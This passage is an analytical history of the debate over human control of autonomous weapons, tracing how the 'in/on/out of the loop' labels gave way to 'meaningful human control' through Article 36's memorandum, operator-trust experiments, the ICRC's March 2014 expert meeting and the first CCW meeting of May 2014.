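The memorandum then argues that a person may be "in", "on" or "touching" the loop without exercising meaningful control. Its example is someone who presses a "fire button" whenever a lamp lights up and knows nothing else. Nobody had proposed "touching" as a category, and the word was presumably a joke. Horowitz and Scharre credit a similar case, with a light bulb, to Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012).

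On the ship's gun, the software would switch on a lamp when an object matched its criteria, and a sailor with no radar screen or window would press a button to fire the gun. By Human Rights Watch's definition, the sailor is in the loop because the gun fires only on a human command. But if an engineer replaced the sailor with a relay that closed whenever the lamp lit up, the gun would fire at the same objects, without the short delay or the small chance that the sailor was asleep.

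The sailor meets the April list's requirement for action but not its requirement for information. Human Rights Watch's rule about limited supervision does not cover the sailor's case, just as it did not cover Thurnher's rubber stamp. The US directive works somewhat better here, because its semi-autonomous class requires that a human operator has selected the target, and a person who sees only a lamp has hardly done that.

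A single imaginary sailor is enough to prove the memorandum's claim that a place in the loop does not "in itself" guarantee control. The example doesn't prove that a place in the loop is worthless, or that real crews behave like this. Horowitz and Scharre describe an operator who also relies on machines but is in a different position, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot's thumb movement would look the same as the sailor's. The pilot may have seconds to decide, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the missile, the likely targets and the wider situation.

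In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, used the fire button example again when he urged the US Defense Department to give up the loop terms. He borrowed from three legal scholars a list of nine roles that a person can have in an automated decision, including correcting errors, taking the blame, slowing things down and keeping a job that a machine could do. A person in any of these roles counts equally as a "human in the loop".

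After setting the loop aside, Article 36 asks states the memorandum's main question: "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" It also asks narrower questions, including when control ceases to be meaningful and how far programming can count as human control. In its speech to the meeting on 14 November, Article 36 (2013) urged states to concentrate on defining the phrase and warned against a debate "wholly focused on hypothetical scenarios". The memorandum accordingly applies the question to a weapon that armies already had.

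### A shell that picks its own vehicle

The weapon is the sensor-fused munition, and the memorandum names two examples, the SMArt 155 and the BONUS. A commander decides on a target area shortly before launch but cannot influence what the munition hits after that. A gun fires the munition over the area, and sensors search for an object that meets set criteria, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The munition homes in on the first object that meets them and detonates. If it finds nothing, it disables itself.

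The loop terms give this weapon more than one label:

| Decision counted | Who or what decides | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to attack this area now | The commander | In the loop |
| Which vehicle to hit | Sensors and software | Out of the loop |
| Whether to continue a series of shells that a gun fires automatically while the commander watches by drone | The gun, unless the commander stops it | On the loop |

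The last row adds a drone and an automatic gun to the memorandum's example without changing the shell itself. Human Rights Watch's definitions concern the selection of targets after activation, so strictly applied they put a single shell "out of the loop", which would seem strange to an artillery officer who had just chosen the place and given the order to fire. The US directive has a similar difficulty. The shell is arguably semi-autonomous if the officer aims at a known column of tanks, because a human has then selected the "specific target group" it attacks, but the same shell looks autonomous if the officer only suspects that tanks are in the area.

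DiNapoli finds the same problem with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if the loop includes only the car's speed and distance.

The memorandum instead asks about the indicators that the sensors look for, the area they search and how long they search it.

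The shell can detect an enemy tank only indirectly, by its hot engine, which the memorandum calls a "proxy indicator". A tractor, a lorry or a school bus also has a hot engine. Article 36 wanted states to disclose what else would match their weapons' target criteria and what research they had done to find out. Without that knowledge, it argued, a commander could not apply the law to a particular attack, and a government could not carry out the legal review of new weapons that a 1977 treaty requires. A better sensor would not fully solve the problem, because the same vehicle may be a lawful target in one place and immune from attack in another.

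If the area is small and fixed, the commander can find out what is in it. Doubling its width quadruples the ground to check.

**Duration.** Suppose a civilian lorry that fits the target criteria drives through the area every two minutes on average. A shell that searches for 20 seconds will encounter a lorry about one time in six. If a weapon searches for an hour, about 30 lorries will pass in that time. Because the weapon attacks the first match, it may well hit a lorry before any tank arrives.

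These questions separate cases that fall under the same loop term. An officer who fires a shell at tanks in an empty desert has the same place in the loop as one who fires a shell at a road into a town at eight in the morning. The questions about indicators, area and time are needed to show that only the first officer knows what the shell is likely to hit.

The memorandum sets no limits on area or time, though. It says that a commander "should be expected" to have the necessary information if the area is small and the time short, and that states must keep these parameters "tight enough to ensure meaningful human control", which is circular. Article 36 also expects such a commander to be able to suspend or cancel an attack. With this munition the commander can do that only before launch, since nobody can call the shell back. Article 36 never states whether the shell passes its test. The memorandum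 says that nobody had yet deployed fully autonomous weapons, so Article 36 evidently did not count the shell as one. The April press release, however, had acknowledged that in some existing systems "the weapon makes the final choice of target".

A diplomat can ask another government how many square metres a munition searches and for how many seconds, then compare the answer with the one for the next model. In the memorandum, Article 36 demanded that states explain how they controlled weapons they already owned before making promises about future ones. Otherwise, it warned, each improvement in sensors would become a reason to let weapons operate alone "over ever wider areas for longer periods of time".

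### Experiments on people who take advice from machines

Critics of the loop terms often assume that real operators come to act like the sailor and approve whatever the machine proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is algorithm aversion. Experiments with targeting tasks have found both.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. In the first of its two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again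 and chose whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinion was random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. They did retain some judgment, because accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often. Those who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who kept theirs.

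Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make people doubt their own memory, not to resemble military target identification. The participants had nothing to check the robot against, which is close to the sailor's situation. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they lack information, but it is weak evidence about operators who have it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, pictures of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile, judging by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done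 the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the AI had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way, while the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

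Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. But that figure may include cases in which a cadet's answer already matched the AI's advice. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets got any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44 per cent with an AI). If they used those trials, a cadet who answered correctly, got matching advice from the AI and kept the answer was counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

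The largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July and describes a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel and found algorithm aversion instead of the automation bias they had been led to expect, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an account of what appears to be the same research. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine, but the gap vanished when they received more detail. The account also warns against relying on a single study.

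Participants may have trusted human and machine sources too much, so a gap between the two does not show whether they approved the right strikes. None of these experiments tested a long watch with a machine that is almost always right, which is when a lamp and a button would be most dangerous. The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment gave random advice, and the advice in the West Point study was randomly right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones, so people might supervise a reliable weapon less well than these experiments suggest. They could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, which is the error that matters most for an operator on the loop.

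Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The crew were in the loop and did not simply approve the system's output.

The evidence therefore supports the memorandum's modest claim better than the popular version. People who give the command or hold a veto do not generally approve whatever the machine proposes. How well they judge varies with their training, what they can see for themselves and what they know about the machine, none of which the term "in the loop" describes. The worry about automatic approval remains current as armed forces adopt software that recommends targets. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) backed calls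 for states to ensure that life-and-death decisions "are not de facto automated".

### What the labels were for

Defenders of the loop terms can answer that the memorandum faults the terms for not conveying something they were never meant to convey. Paul Scharre defended the terms on the legal website Just Security in July 2014. He wrote that the distinctions matter because the machine gains freedom of action and humans have less direct control from "in" to "on" to "out of the loop". On this view, the labels describe the command relationship between person and machine, not whether the person is awake, informed or competent.

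This is right as an account of the 2012 definitions. But the distinction still matters in practice, because if the operator falls asleep, a gun that only allows a veto can still fire, while one that needs a command cannot. An engineer needs to know which kind of gun it is, and the term "meaningful human control" would not specify that.

But people used the loop labels for more than describing weapons. Officials offered "a human in the loop" as a reassurance, and Human Rights Watch used the categories to define which weapons states should ban. Human Rights Watch and Heyns had already doubted that every human on the loop was really supervising. Article 36's example of the fire button raised the same doubt about humans in the loop, a category neither had questioned.

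In a 2014 paper, UNIDIR argued that the new phrase was more precise than the "somewhat ambiguous" loop, that it made the quality of control explicit, and that it implied a human was responsible for each attack. The claim about precision is doubtful. The same paper calls "meaningful" an "inherently subjective concept", and two observers could more easily agree on whether a gun has a veto switch than on whether its crew's control is meaningful. The new phrase addresses the issue that matters but leaves open what counts as enough control, while the loop terms are fairly clear about a narrower issue.

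### Human Rights Watch changes its wording

Human Rights Watch, which had defined the three categories in November 2012, was using the new phrase within a year. In a memorandum for CCW delegates dated 13 November 2013, it described weapons that would fire "without meaningful human intervention". The next day, it told the meeting that there should always be "meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions". It did not mention the loop in that speech. Human Rights Watch did not withdraw its categories or explain the change, and it had no need to, since it still demanded a ban.

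Article 36 wanted control over "individual attacks", whereas Human Rights Watch wanted it over "targeting and kill decisions". This difference could determine whether the sensor-fused shell is under meaningful human control. If the attack is the firing of one shell at one small area, a well-informed commander may control it meaningfully. But if the kill decision is the choice of which vehicle to hit, the sensors make it and no human controls it. The new vocabulary therefore had the same problem that Article 36 had exposed in the loop terms, which is that the answer depends on which decision one counts.

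UNIDIR noted in 2014 that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", and that without them the control might apply to a weapon, some of its functions or each attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) has since adopted a broader wording, telling the CCW's expert group in May 2025 that it had "consistently called for meaningful human control over the use of force". That wording would cover both the commander's order and the shell's selection of a vehicle.

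## The ICRC expert meeting of March 2014

While campaigners were settling on "meaningful human control", the ICRC was still working out how to define the weapons. It had begun with its own distinction between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons, set out in *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2011), a working document for that year's International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Neither definition uses the terms "in", "on" or "out of the loop".

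In the 2011 wording, an automated weapon functions in a "self-contained and independent manner" after people deploy it, detecting a particular type of target and then firing or detonating. An autonomous weapon "can learn or adapt its functioning in response to changing circumstances", and a truly autonomous one would need artificial intelligence capable of applying humanitarian law.

These terms classify weapons by their software rather than by the person's role, so they don't correspond to the loop categories. The ship's gun is automated whether or not its crew can stop it, because it only compares radar readings with fixed criteria. A robot that learned from experience what to attack, but requested an operator's approval before each shot, would be autonomous and still have a human in the loop.

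### Participants and vocabulary

The ICRC held its meeting at the Château de Penthes in Geneva from 26 to 28 March 2014. The 21 governments that sent experts included all five permanent members of the Security Council, as well as Israel and South Korea, whose sentry guns Alston had described. The 13 independent experts included Heyns, Sharkey, Asaro, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who thought machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

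Participants had received a background paper, dated 17 March, by Neil Davison, Nathalie Weizmann and Isabel Robinson of the ICRC. The paper's definitions were for use at the meeting and did not commit anyone, including the ICRC.

Speakers at the meeting used both the old and new vocabularies. The ICRC printed summaries of eight talks. Sharkey, Heyns and Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, used loop terms in theirs, and Sharkey, Heyns and Asaro called for "meaningful" control. None of the eight summaries contains "on the loop", which appears only in the ICRC's summary of the discussions and in the background paper.

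Righetti used "supervised autonomy" differently from Heyns's 2013 UN report, where it meant a human on the loop with a veto. In his talk, Righetti applied the term to robots whose operator stays "in the loop" and does the thinking that the robot cannot do. His example was an American competition for disaster-relief robots, in which an operator could tell the robot where to step or what to do next.

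Two British officials drew a distinction similar to the one the ICRC had made in 2011. They said that an automated system follows pre-set rules with predictable outcomes, while an autonomous one is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Britain would not permit the autonomous release of weapons, and it preferred remotely piloted systems to highly automated ones. However, the officials thought that a person could exercise human control over Britain's existing automated weapons by setting their parameters in advance. Article 36 had objected to this reading of Lord Astor's promise a year earlier. The British definition of autonomy also made the promise easy to keep, because no existing weapon could understand intent.

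### Critical functions

Military writers often place machines on a continuum from remote-controlled through automated to autonomous, and Heyns had used a similar scale. In the third section of their paper, on definitions, Davison, Weizmann and Robinson doubted that such a continuum was useful for weapons, because one weapon can be at several points on it at once. An armed drone, usually described as remote-controlled, may take off, land, navigate and respond to a lost signal by itself while its crew decides what to hit. A single rating for the whole aircraft would combine these functions, so a lawyer could not tell from it who chooses the target.

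The paper therefore considered only the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that "can independently select and attack targets, with or without human oversight". Under this definition, a drone does not qualify merely because it can land itself, but a gun fixed to a ship's deck may qualify if it can select and attack targets on its own.

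They also dropped the 2011 distinction between automated and autonomous weapons. They wrote that both can select and attack targets within the limits of their programming, and that the only apparent difference is the degree of "freedom" each has in doing so.

The ICRC paper reproduces Human Rights Watch's three loop definitions beside those of the US directive, Heyns and the ICRC's own 2011 report. It says that all of these definitions include weapons that select and attack targets independently and exclude those that do so only under remote control. That does not fit Human Rights Watch's "in the loop" class or the American semi-autonomous class, both of which depend on a human decision, so the statement was presumably meant to cover only the definitions of an *autonomous* weapon. Even then, Human Rights Watch had counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous only if the supervision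 was very limited, while the ICRC paper counted every such weapon.

Applied to four weapons, the new definition gives these results:

| Weapon | Who or what finds and tracks the target | Who or what selects it | Who or what decides to fire | Loop position | Autonomous under the ICRC paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone whose crew does all the targeting by camera | Crew | Crew | Crew | In | No |
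| Sentry gun that picks out an intruder and waits for approval | Software | Software proposes, operator approves | Operator | In | Unclear |
| Ship's gun that its crew can stop in time | Software | Software | Software, unless the crew intervenes | On | Yes |
| The same gun with nobody able to stop it | Software | Software | Software | Out | Yes |

Under the ICRC's approach, weapons with a human on the loop and weapons with a human out of the loop fall into the same class, which excludes fully remote-controlled weapons. The ICRC therefore did not need the threshold for adequate supervision that Human Rights Watch and Heyns had failed to set, because the operator's speed did not affect whether a weapon belonged in the discussion.

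The drawback was that the class was very large, and included the Phalanx, the Patriot, Israel's Iron Dome and many guided missiles. A state that owned such weapons could hardly agree to ban the whole class, but the ICRC was not asking for a ban. Its summary suggests studying existing weapons to learn how much autonomy is acceptable and what human control is appropriate.

The South Korean sentry gun is harder to classify. The drafters excluded weapons that people control remotely for "all aspects of the targeting and firing process" and included any with autonomy in that process. A gun that finds and tracks an intruder by itself has some autonomy in that process, but it does not attack independently if it waits for an order. However, the drafters also wrote that a remote-controlled weapon able to select or attack targets by itself becomes de facto semi-autonomous or autonomous. On that view,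 the gun would be included even while its crew had to approve each shot.

### One munition with two labels

The loop terms came up in the session on existing weapons, where a speaker matched them to the three American classes: "semi-autonomous" with "in the loop", "supervised autonomous" with "on the loop" and "autonomous" with "out of the loop". The summary does not name the speaker, but the agenda lists only two for that session, Paul Scharre and an Indian defence official, Dinesh Kumar Yadvendra. Scharre is the more likely, since he presented US policy the next day.

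The speaker's examples show that the labels don't reliably distinguish weapons by whether a human chooses the particular object they hit. The speaker classed loitering munitions, which circle over an area, search for targets such as radars and attack them, as "out of the loop", but classed homing munitions that fly to a location and then search for targets of a programmed type, such as tanks, as "in the loop". After launch, both kinds select the particular object they hit without further human command.

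The US directive can separate them, as it could with Article 36's sensor-fused shells, if an officer has chosen the group of targets. The background paper, however, lists both kinds of munition, along with those same shells, among weapons with some autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC's volume therefore describes tank-hunting munitions both as having a human in the loop and as partly autonomous. The description by critical functions is more informative because it specifies that the munition chooses its targets.

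Grouping "on" with "out" hides a difference, since a crew that can stop a gun may save an airliner. The drafters knew that supervision often fails. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery's system mistook two friendly jets for incoming rockets and shot them down. Military researchers blamed automation bias and "undisciplined automation", by which they meant automating too many functions without working out how operators would monitor and override them. The drafters noted that people disagree about what to do when operators have too little time. Some want to remove the human, who cannot keep up, while others want to redesign the system so that the human can.

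The paper later discussed the "human-on-the-loop" model through Asaro's work. Asaro had called it a middle position and argued that including a human in a lethal decision is "a necessary, but not a sufficient requirement". He held that the person also needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. In other words, the paper added, the process "should allow meaningful human control". The paper used loop terms only when reporting other people's schemes. Otherwise it described the machine by its critical functions and the human role as "meaningful human control", the phrase Article 36 had promoted.

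### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey proposed replacing levels of autonomy with levels of "human supervisory control", which describe what the person does. He wanted to divide work between people and computers according to what each does well. He argued that computers are better at calculating, searching large amounts of data and responding quickly, while people are better at deliberating and at applying experience to new situations. When people fail at a task, that doesn't show a machine would do it better, because the designers may have given them a job that does not suit human psychology.

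The first three columns below give Sharkey's scale and his verdicts. He did not match his levels to loop positions, so the positions in the last column are based on Human Rights Watch's definitions.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Loop position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable, with adequate consideration of the decision-making environment | In |
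| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable on the same condition | In |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve it | Could be acceptable, with adequate time to deliberate | In |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable risk of mishap | On |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable risk of mishap | Out |

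"In the loop" covers three of the five levels, but the operator's job differs at each. Suppose an operator is looking for a rocket launcher in a village. At level 1, the operator searches the camera picture, finds a lorry with launch rails and considers whether to attack it. At level 2, the software marks five lorries, and the operator can compare them but may never look at one it did not mark. At level 3, the software shows one lorry, and the operator approves or rejects the attack. In every case the weapon fires only on a human command, so all three operators are "in the loop" under Human Rights Watch's definition.

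Thurnher's "rubber stamp" and Article 36's sailor with the fire button both fall under Level 3. Sharkey's demand for time to deliberate would help an operator who has to approve targets too quickly. It would not help the sailor, who would learn nothing about the target from looking at the lamp for longer, unless "deliberation" implies having information about the target to consider.

The scale is less precise about vetoes. At level 4, the human has "restricted time" for a veto, but every veto has a time limit, and Sharkey did not specify how short the limit must be at level 4. An operator with half a minute to decide might belong at level 4 or at a level missing from the table.

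Sharkey's treatment of the Phalanx shows that the level of control alone cannot determine whether a weapon is acceptable. A gun that selects a missile as its target and gives its crew seconds to stop the attack looks like level 4, which he called unacceptable. But in a footnote he wrote that the Phalanx and similar defences "may be acceptable when used against military objects". They repeat a small set of actions in uncluttered places, they pose little risk to civilians, and people watch them constantly, ready to shut them down. The exception is sensible, and Heyns's 2013 report should have included it. But it depends on the target and the surroundings, which the five levels do not take into account.

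Sharkey did not count these guns as fully autonomous either. He told the meeting that nobody had yet fielded an autonomous combat platform, while the ICRC's summary states that weapons with significant autonomy in selecting and attacking targets were already in use. The two statements largely describe the same weapons but use different definitions.

Engineers usually use "supervisory control" to mean overseeing an automated system while being able to step in, which is close to "on the loop". Sharkey extended the term to cover a person who chooses every target and even a weapon that attacks with no human involvement. The ICRC used the term more narrowly when it returned to supervision in 2018 and 2019.

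### Sassòli's objection

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, also spoke at the meeting. In an article published that year, *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Sassòli 2014), he called the presence or absence of human intervention "a relative distinction". He said the same of the distinction between humans "in", "on" and "out of the loop", which he found "therefore not very helpful". He reasoned that people will inevitably be involved, either in overseeing the weapon or at least in producing and programming it.

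The fact only weakly supports the conclusion. The loop terms describe what happens after activation, and the power to veto an action is still different from the power to order it, even when a person wrote the program. The terms are relative, but people still find relative terms such as "hot" and "cold" helpful.

Sassòli made a better argument in his talk, although he did not direct it at the loop terms. He said that humanitarian law binds only human beings, but that those people may be far from the attack in place and time. They must define the parameters for the attack and ensure that the robot keeps to them and has the information it needs to apply them. A lawyer therefore has to ask what those people knew and decided, whether at the console or a week before the attack.

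Sassòli saw one serious limit in applying the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. He could imagine a robot estimating the danger to civilians, but the military advantage changes with the commander's plans and with events elsewhere, so the machine "must be constantly updated about military operations and plans".

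Suppose a commander programs a weapon at six in the morning to destroy a bridge that an enemy column will cross at ten. Some damage to the houses beside the bridge may be lawful. At eight the column turns back, and destroying the bridge would now achieve almost nothing. The weapon's sensors cannot detect this because the bridge and the houses look the same, so someone has to send it the new information.

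The officer who sends that update neither commands the shot nor vetoes it, and so is neither in nor on the loop as Human Rights Watch defined those terms. But the lawfulness of the attack may depend on this officer. The three positions therefore omit a form of human involvement that the law may require, which is a stronger reason to find them unhelpful than the one Sassòli gave.

He was also more hopeful about autonomous weapons than most critics of the loop terms. He argued that it is easier to expect lawful conduct from someone designing a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier in battle. He used the ICRC's 2011 definition, under which an autonomous weapon learns or adapts, and so wrote that none yet existed.

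Sassòli and Sharkey both misread the US directive, as Human Rights Watch had in 2013. Sharkey cited it as an example of states proposing to "keep a person in the control loop", and Sassòli took it to bar producers from programming machines that make the final decision on targets. The directive contains neither requirement. People outside the Pentagon evidently took "human judgment over the use of force" to mean a human in the loop.

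### What the summary recorded about human control

The ICRC (2014) published its summary of the meeting on 9 May, in time for the first CCW meeting of experts later that month. The summary records support for keeping human control over selecting and attacking targets, but "less clarity" about what would make that control meaningful. Several participants found "appropriate" control equally unclear. Some wanted a new legal norm that would require and define meaningful human control, while others thought existing law was sufficient.

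The summary describes broad agreement on human control, though the ICRC cautioned that it was reporting only "a sense of the views among those who spoke". Agreement was also easy because speakers could mean different things by control. The British officials thought that setting a weapon's parameters beforehand could be enough, while Sharkey wanted a person to choose or approve each target. The sensor-fused shell would meet the British standard, but it would fail Sharkey's if the target is the vehicle rather than the area. Arkin doubted the value of human control, calling human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain" because of the atrocities they commit. He nevertheless wanted robots to work alongside soldiers and supported a moratorium in the meantime.

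One participant asked how meaningful supervision could be if the time to intervene was extremely short. Heyns had made the same objection in 2013, but with the phrase "meaningful human control", people could raise it without reclassifying the weapon.

Participants also listed nine factors that influence how much autonomy armed forces accept in weapons they already have. One is how people interact with the weapon and oversee it. Others include the type of target, how cluttered the surroundings are, how far the weapon can move and how long it operates. Article 36 had asked states about area and duration four months earlier, and the list suggests that armed forces already took such limits into account. It supports the view that knowing whether a person is in, on or out of the loop is not enough to assess a weapon, but it gives no values for any factor.

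Asaro defined autonomous weapons as systems that select targets and direct force against them "without meaningful human control". The ICRC's definition doesn't mention control, so it counts the Phalanx as an autonomous weapon, and states can then discuss whether its crew has enough control. Under Asaro's definition, states would have to settle that question before they could tell whether the Phalanx was an autonomous weapon. His definition suits a campaign for a ban because it excludes weapons that people control well, but it makes the scope of the ban depend on the least settled term in the debate.

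Heyns's talk shows why the wider loop no longer satisfied him. He now counted the people who manufacture and acquire the weapon as part of it, but he said that "if everyone is responsible, no one is responsible". He still doubted that commanders would understand the technology, and he added that each programmer may have written only one part of the software. Any of these people might answer that "the machine did it", and judges might sympathise.

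Heyns therefore wanted people to have control that could justify holding them responsible, not just a place in the wider loop. He concluded that states should have a duty to ensure meaningful human control "over each attack or use of force", a phrase his 2013 report had not contained. He called for international guidelines on its meaning, which he expected to remain "a contested issue".

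## The first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, May 2014

Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva less than seven weeks after the ICRC's March meeting. The Chatham House Rule had kept remarks at the March meeting from being attributed to particular states, but the record of the May meeting shows which states used which terms.

### The mandate of November 2013

After the Human Rights Council debate, Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, pressed member states to move the subject from the human rights bodies to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. She recalls in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that this was "where I felt it clearly belonged". In October 2013, sixteen states told the committee they wanted the CCW to take up autonomous weapons. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was about to chair the CCW's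 annual meeting and prepared to propose a mandate there.

The CCW states adopted a mandate by consensus on 15 November 2013, and Wareham (2014) reprints the text in *Report on Activities*. They told the chair to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts on "questions related to emerging technologies" in the field of lethal autonomous weapons systems, and to report on it "under his own responsibility". The mandate did not mention a loop, human control or any other human role. It committed states only to talk, and several of them later used the word "emerging" to help argue that the talks did not cover weapons they already owned.

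Eighty-seven countries attended the meeting, which Simon-Michel chaired from 13 to 16 May 2014. (Wareham's own breakdown, 74 parties and signatories plus 12 observers, adds up to 86.) Michael Møller, acting head of the UN in Geneva, opened the meeting by asking delegates to keep the decision to end life "firmly under human control" (UN Geneva 2014). About 30 states then made general statements. The remaining sessions covered technical, ethical, legal and military questions, and each began with talks by invited experts.

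Wareham's report is the fullest account of who said what. It relies on notes that she and other campaigners took, and on statements posted online. The notes are sometimes wrong. In her summary, Norway said that meaningful human control is limited in some weapons already in use. But Norway's published text, *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), says that some highly automatic weapons operate under such tight limits of space and time "that meaningful human control is ensured", which is nearly the opposite. The note-takers were also promoting the phrase "meaningful human control", so they may sometimes have written it down when a delegate said something looser.

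### Who used which words

The table follows Wareham's summaries, except for Norway, where it follows the published text. Quotation marks enclose only words that she marks as a delegate's own.

| Delegation | Loop terms | Other words for the human role |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | "we cannot take humans out of the loop" | Meaningful human control over decisions of life and death |
| Holy See | Humans "must not be taken out-of-the-loop" | "meaningful human intervention" |
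| Sweden | "humans should never be out-of-the-loop" | Humans must go on making targeting decisions |
| Pakistan | "no longer a human in the loop" | Called meaningful human control "vague" |
| Czech Republic | Would accept a ban on "human out-of-the loop" search-and-destroy weapons | None |
| Japan | No plans for lethal weapons with humans out of the loop | No machine should be able to harm a person without human control |
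| Argentina, Austria, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland | None | Meaningful human control |
| Britain | None | Human oversight and meaningful human control |
| Canada | None | Asked what meaningful human control means |
| France | None | Permanent human control |
| Brazil | None | Meaningful supervision |
| Mexico | None | "a significant level of human control" |
| United States | None | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
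| Israel | None | Limits that a human sets |

A year earlier, at the Human Rights Council, only the European Union had used a loop term. Six delegations used one in May 2014, so the loop vocabulary was still spreading among diplomats when "meaningful human control" overtook it. Germany and the Holy See each used both kinds of wording in a single statement and evidently did not see them as competing terms.

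But all six used the loop to name something they rejected, feared or had no plans to build. None of them used it to sort weapons into three classes, and "on the loop" does not occur in Wareham's summaries. Nor did they use any other term for the ship's gun that fires by itself while its crew holds a veto. The Czech delegation came closest to using the loop as a legal boundary, but it needed a second criterion, the weapon's task. It would agree to ban weapons that search for and destroy targets with the human out of the loop, but not defences against aircraft.

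Belarus said that the campaigners' definition of a "man in-the-loop" was hard to translate into Russian. Delegates at UN meetings often listen through interpreters, and an idiom from American military English may make no sense in translation. "Control" is easier to translate, but the Russian *kontrol'* and the French *contrôle* often mean checking or monitoring. A delegate who heard either word could take a demand for human control as a demand for human supervision, which is roughly what "on the loop" means.

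Belarus was the only delegation in these summaries to argue against the loop terms. Ireland came closest to Article 36's point about the fire button when it said that control had to be effective, not just nominal.

### The five governments that Article 36 named

Article 36's web account *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* lists Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as making strong statements about "human control over individual attacks". All five supported human control, but not all in the same form, and the records of their statements do not include the words "individual attacks". The account's subheading also misdates the meeting to May 2015.

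Austria took the strongest position, saying on the last day that weapons without meaningful human control contravene international humanitarian law and asking states to freeze any programmes they had. Acheson reports in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity* that Croatia wanted states to treat meaningful human control as a fundamental element of that law. Wareham's summary of the same speech and Just Security's *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons* have only "human control". It is unclear whether Croatia endorsed Article 36's full phrase or only "human control", which nobody disputed.

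On the first day, Germany called the principle of human control "inherent in international humanitarian law", according to Just Security's *Start of first inter-governmental expert meeting on autonomous weapons*. The next day it said that *meaningful* human control might not be a legal principle but could guide the discussion. The two statements are consistent if the law requires some control and leaves the amount to policy. Germany and Switzerland both asked the other delegations what meaningful human control was. At the end of the week, Switzerland reported "broad consensus" that no state should deploy a weapon without some genuine form of control.

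Norway's general statement defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that search for, identify and attack targets "without a human operator intervening, and without meaningful human control". A weapon has to meet both conditions. A ship's crew might switch on its gun for five minutes in an empty sea, to fire by itself at anything low and fast. No operator intervenes before each shot, but the limits on place and time provide the control, so Norway would not call the gun fully autonomous. If the crew leaves the same gun running for a week under a busy air route, those limits no longer provide control, and the gun would meet both conditions.

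Under Human Rights Watch's definitions, both guns have the human out of the loop if nobody can stop them. Under Norway's definition, only the second gun falls within the debate. But like Asaro's, Norway's definition makes the scope of the talks depend on how much control counts as enough.

These statements left out the phrase "individual attacks", so they did not settle which decision humans have to control. Germany spoke of decisions over life and death. For the sensor-fused shell, that could mean either the commander's order or the shell's selection of a vehicle.

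### Britain, the United States, Israel and Canada

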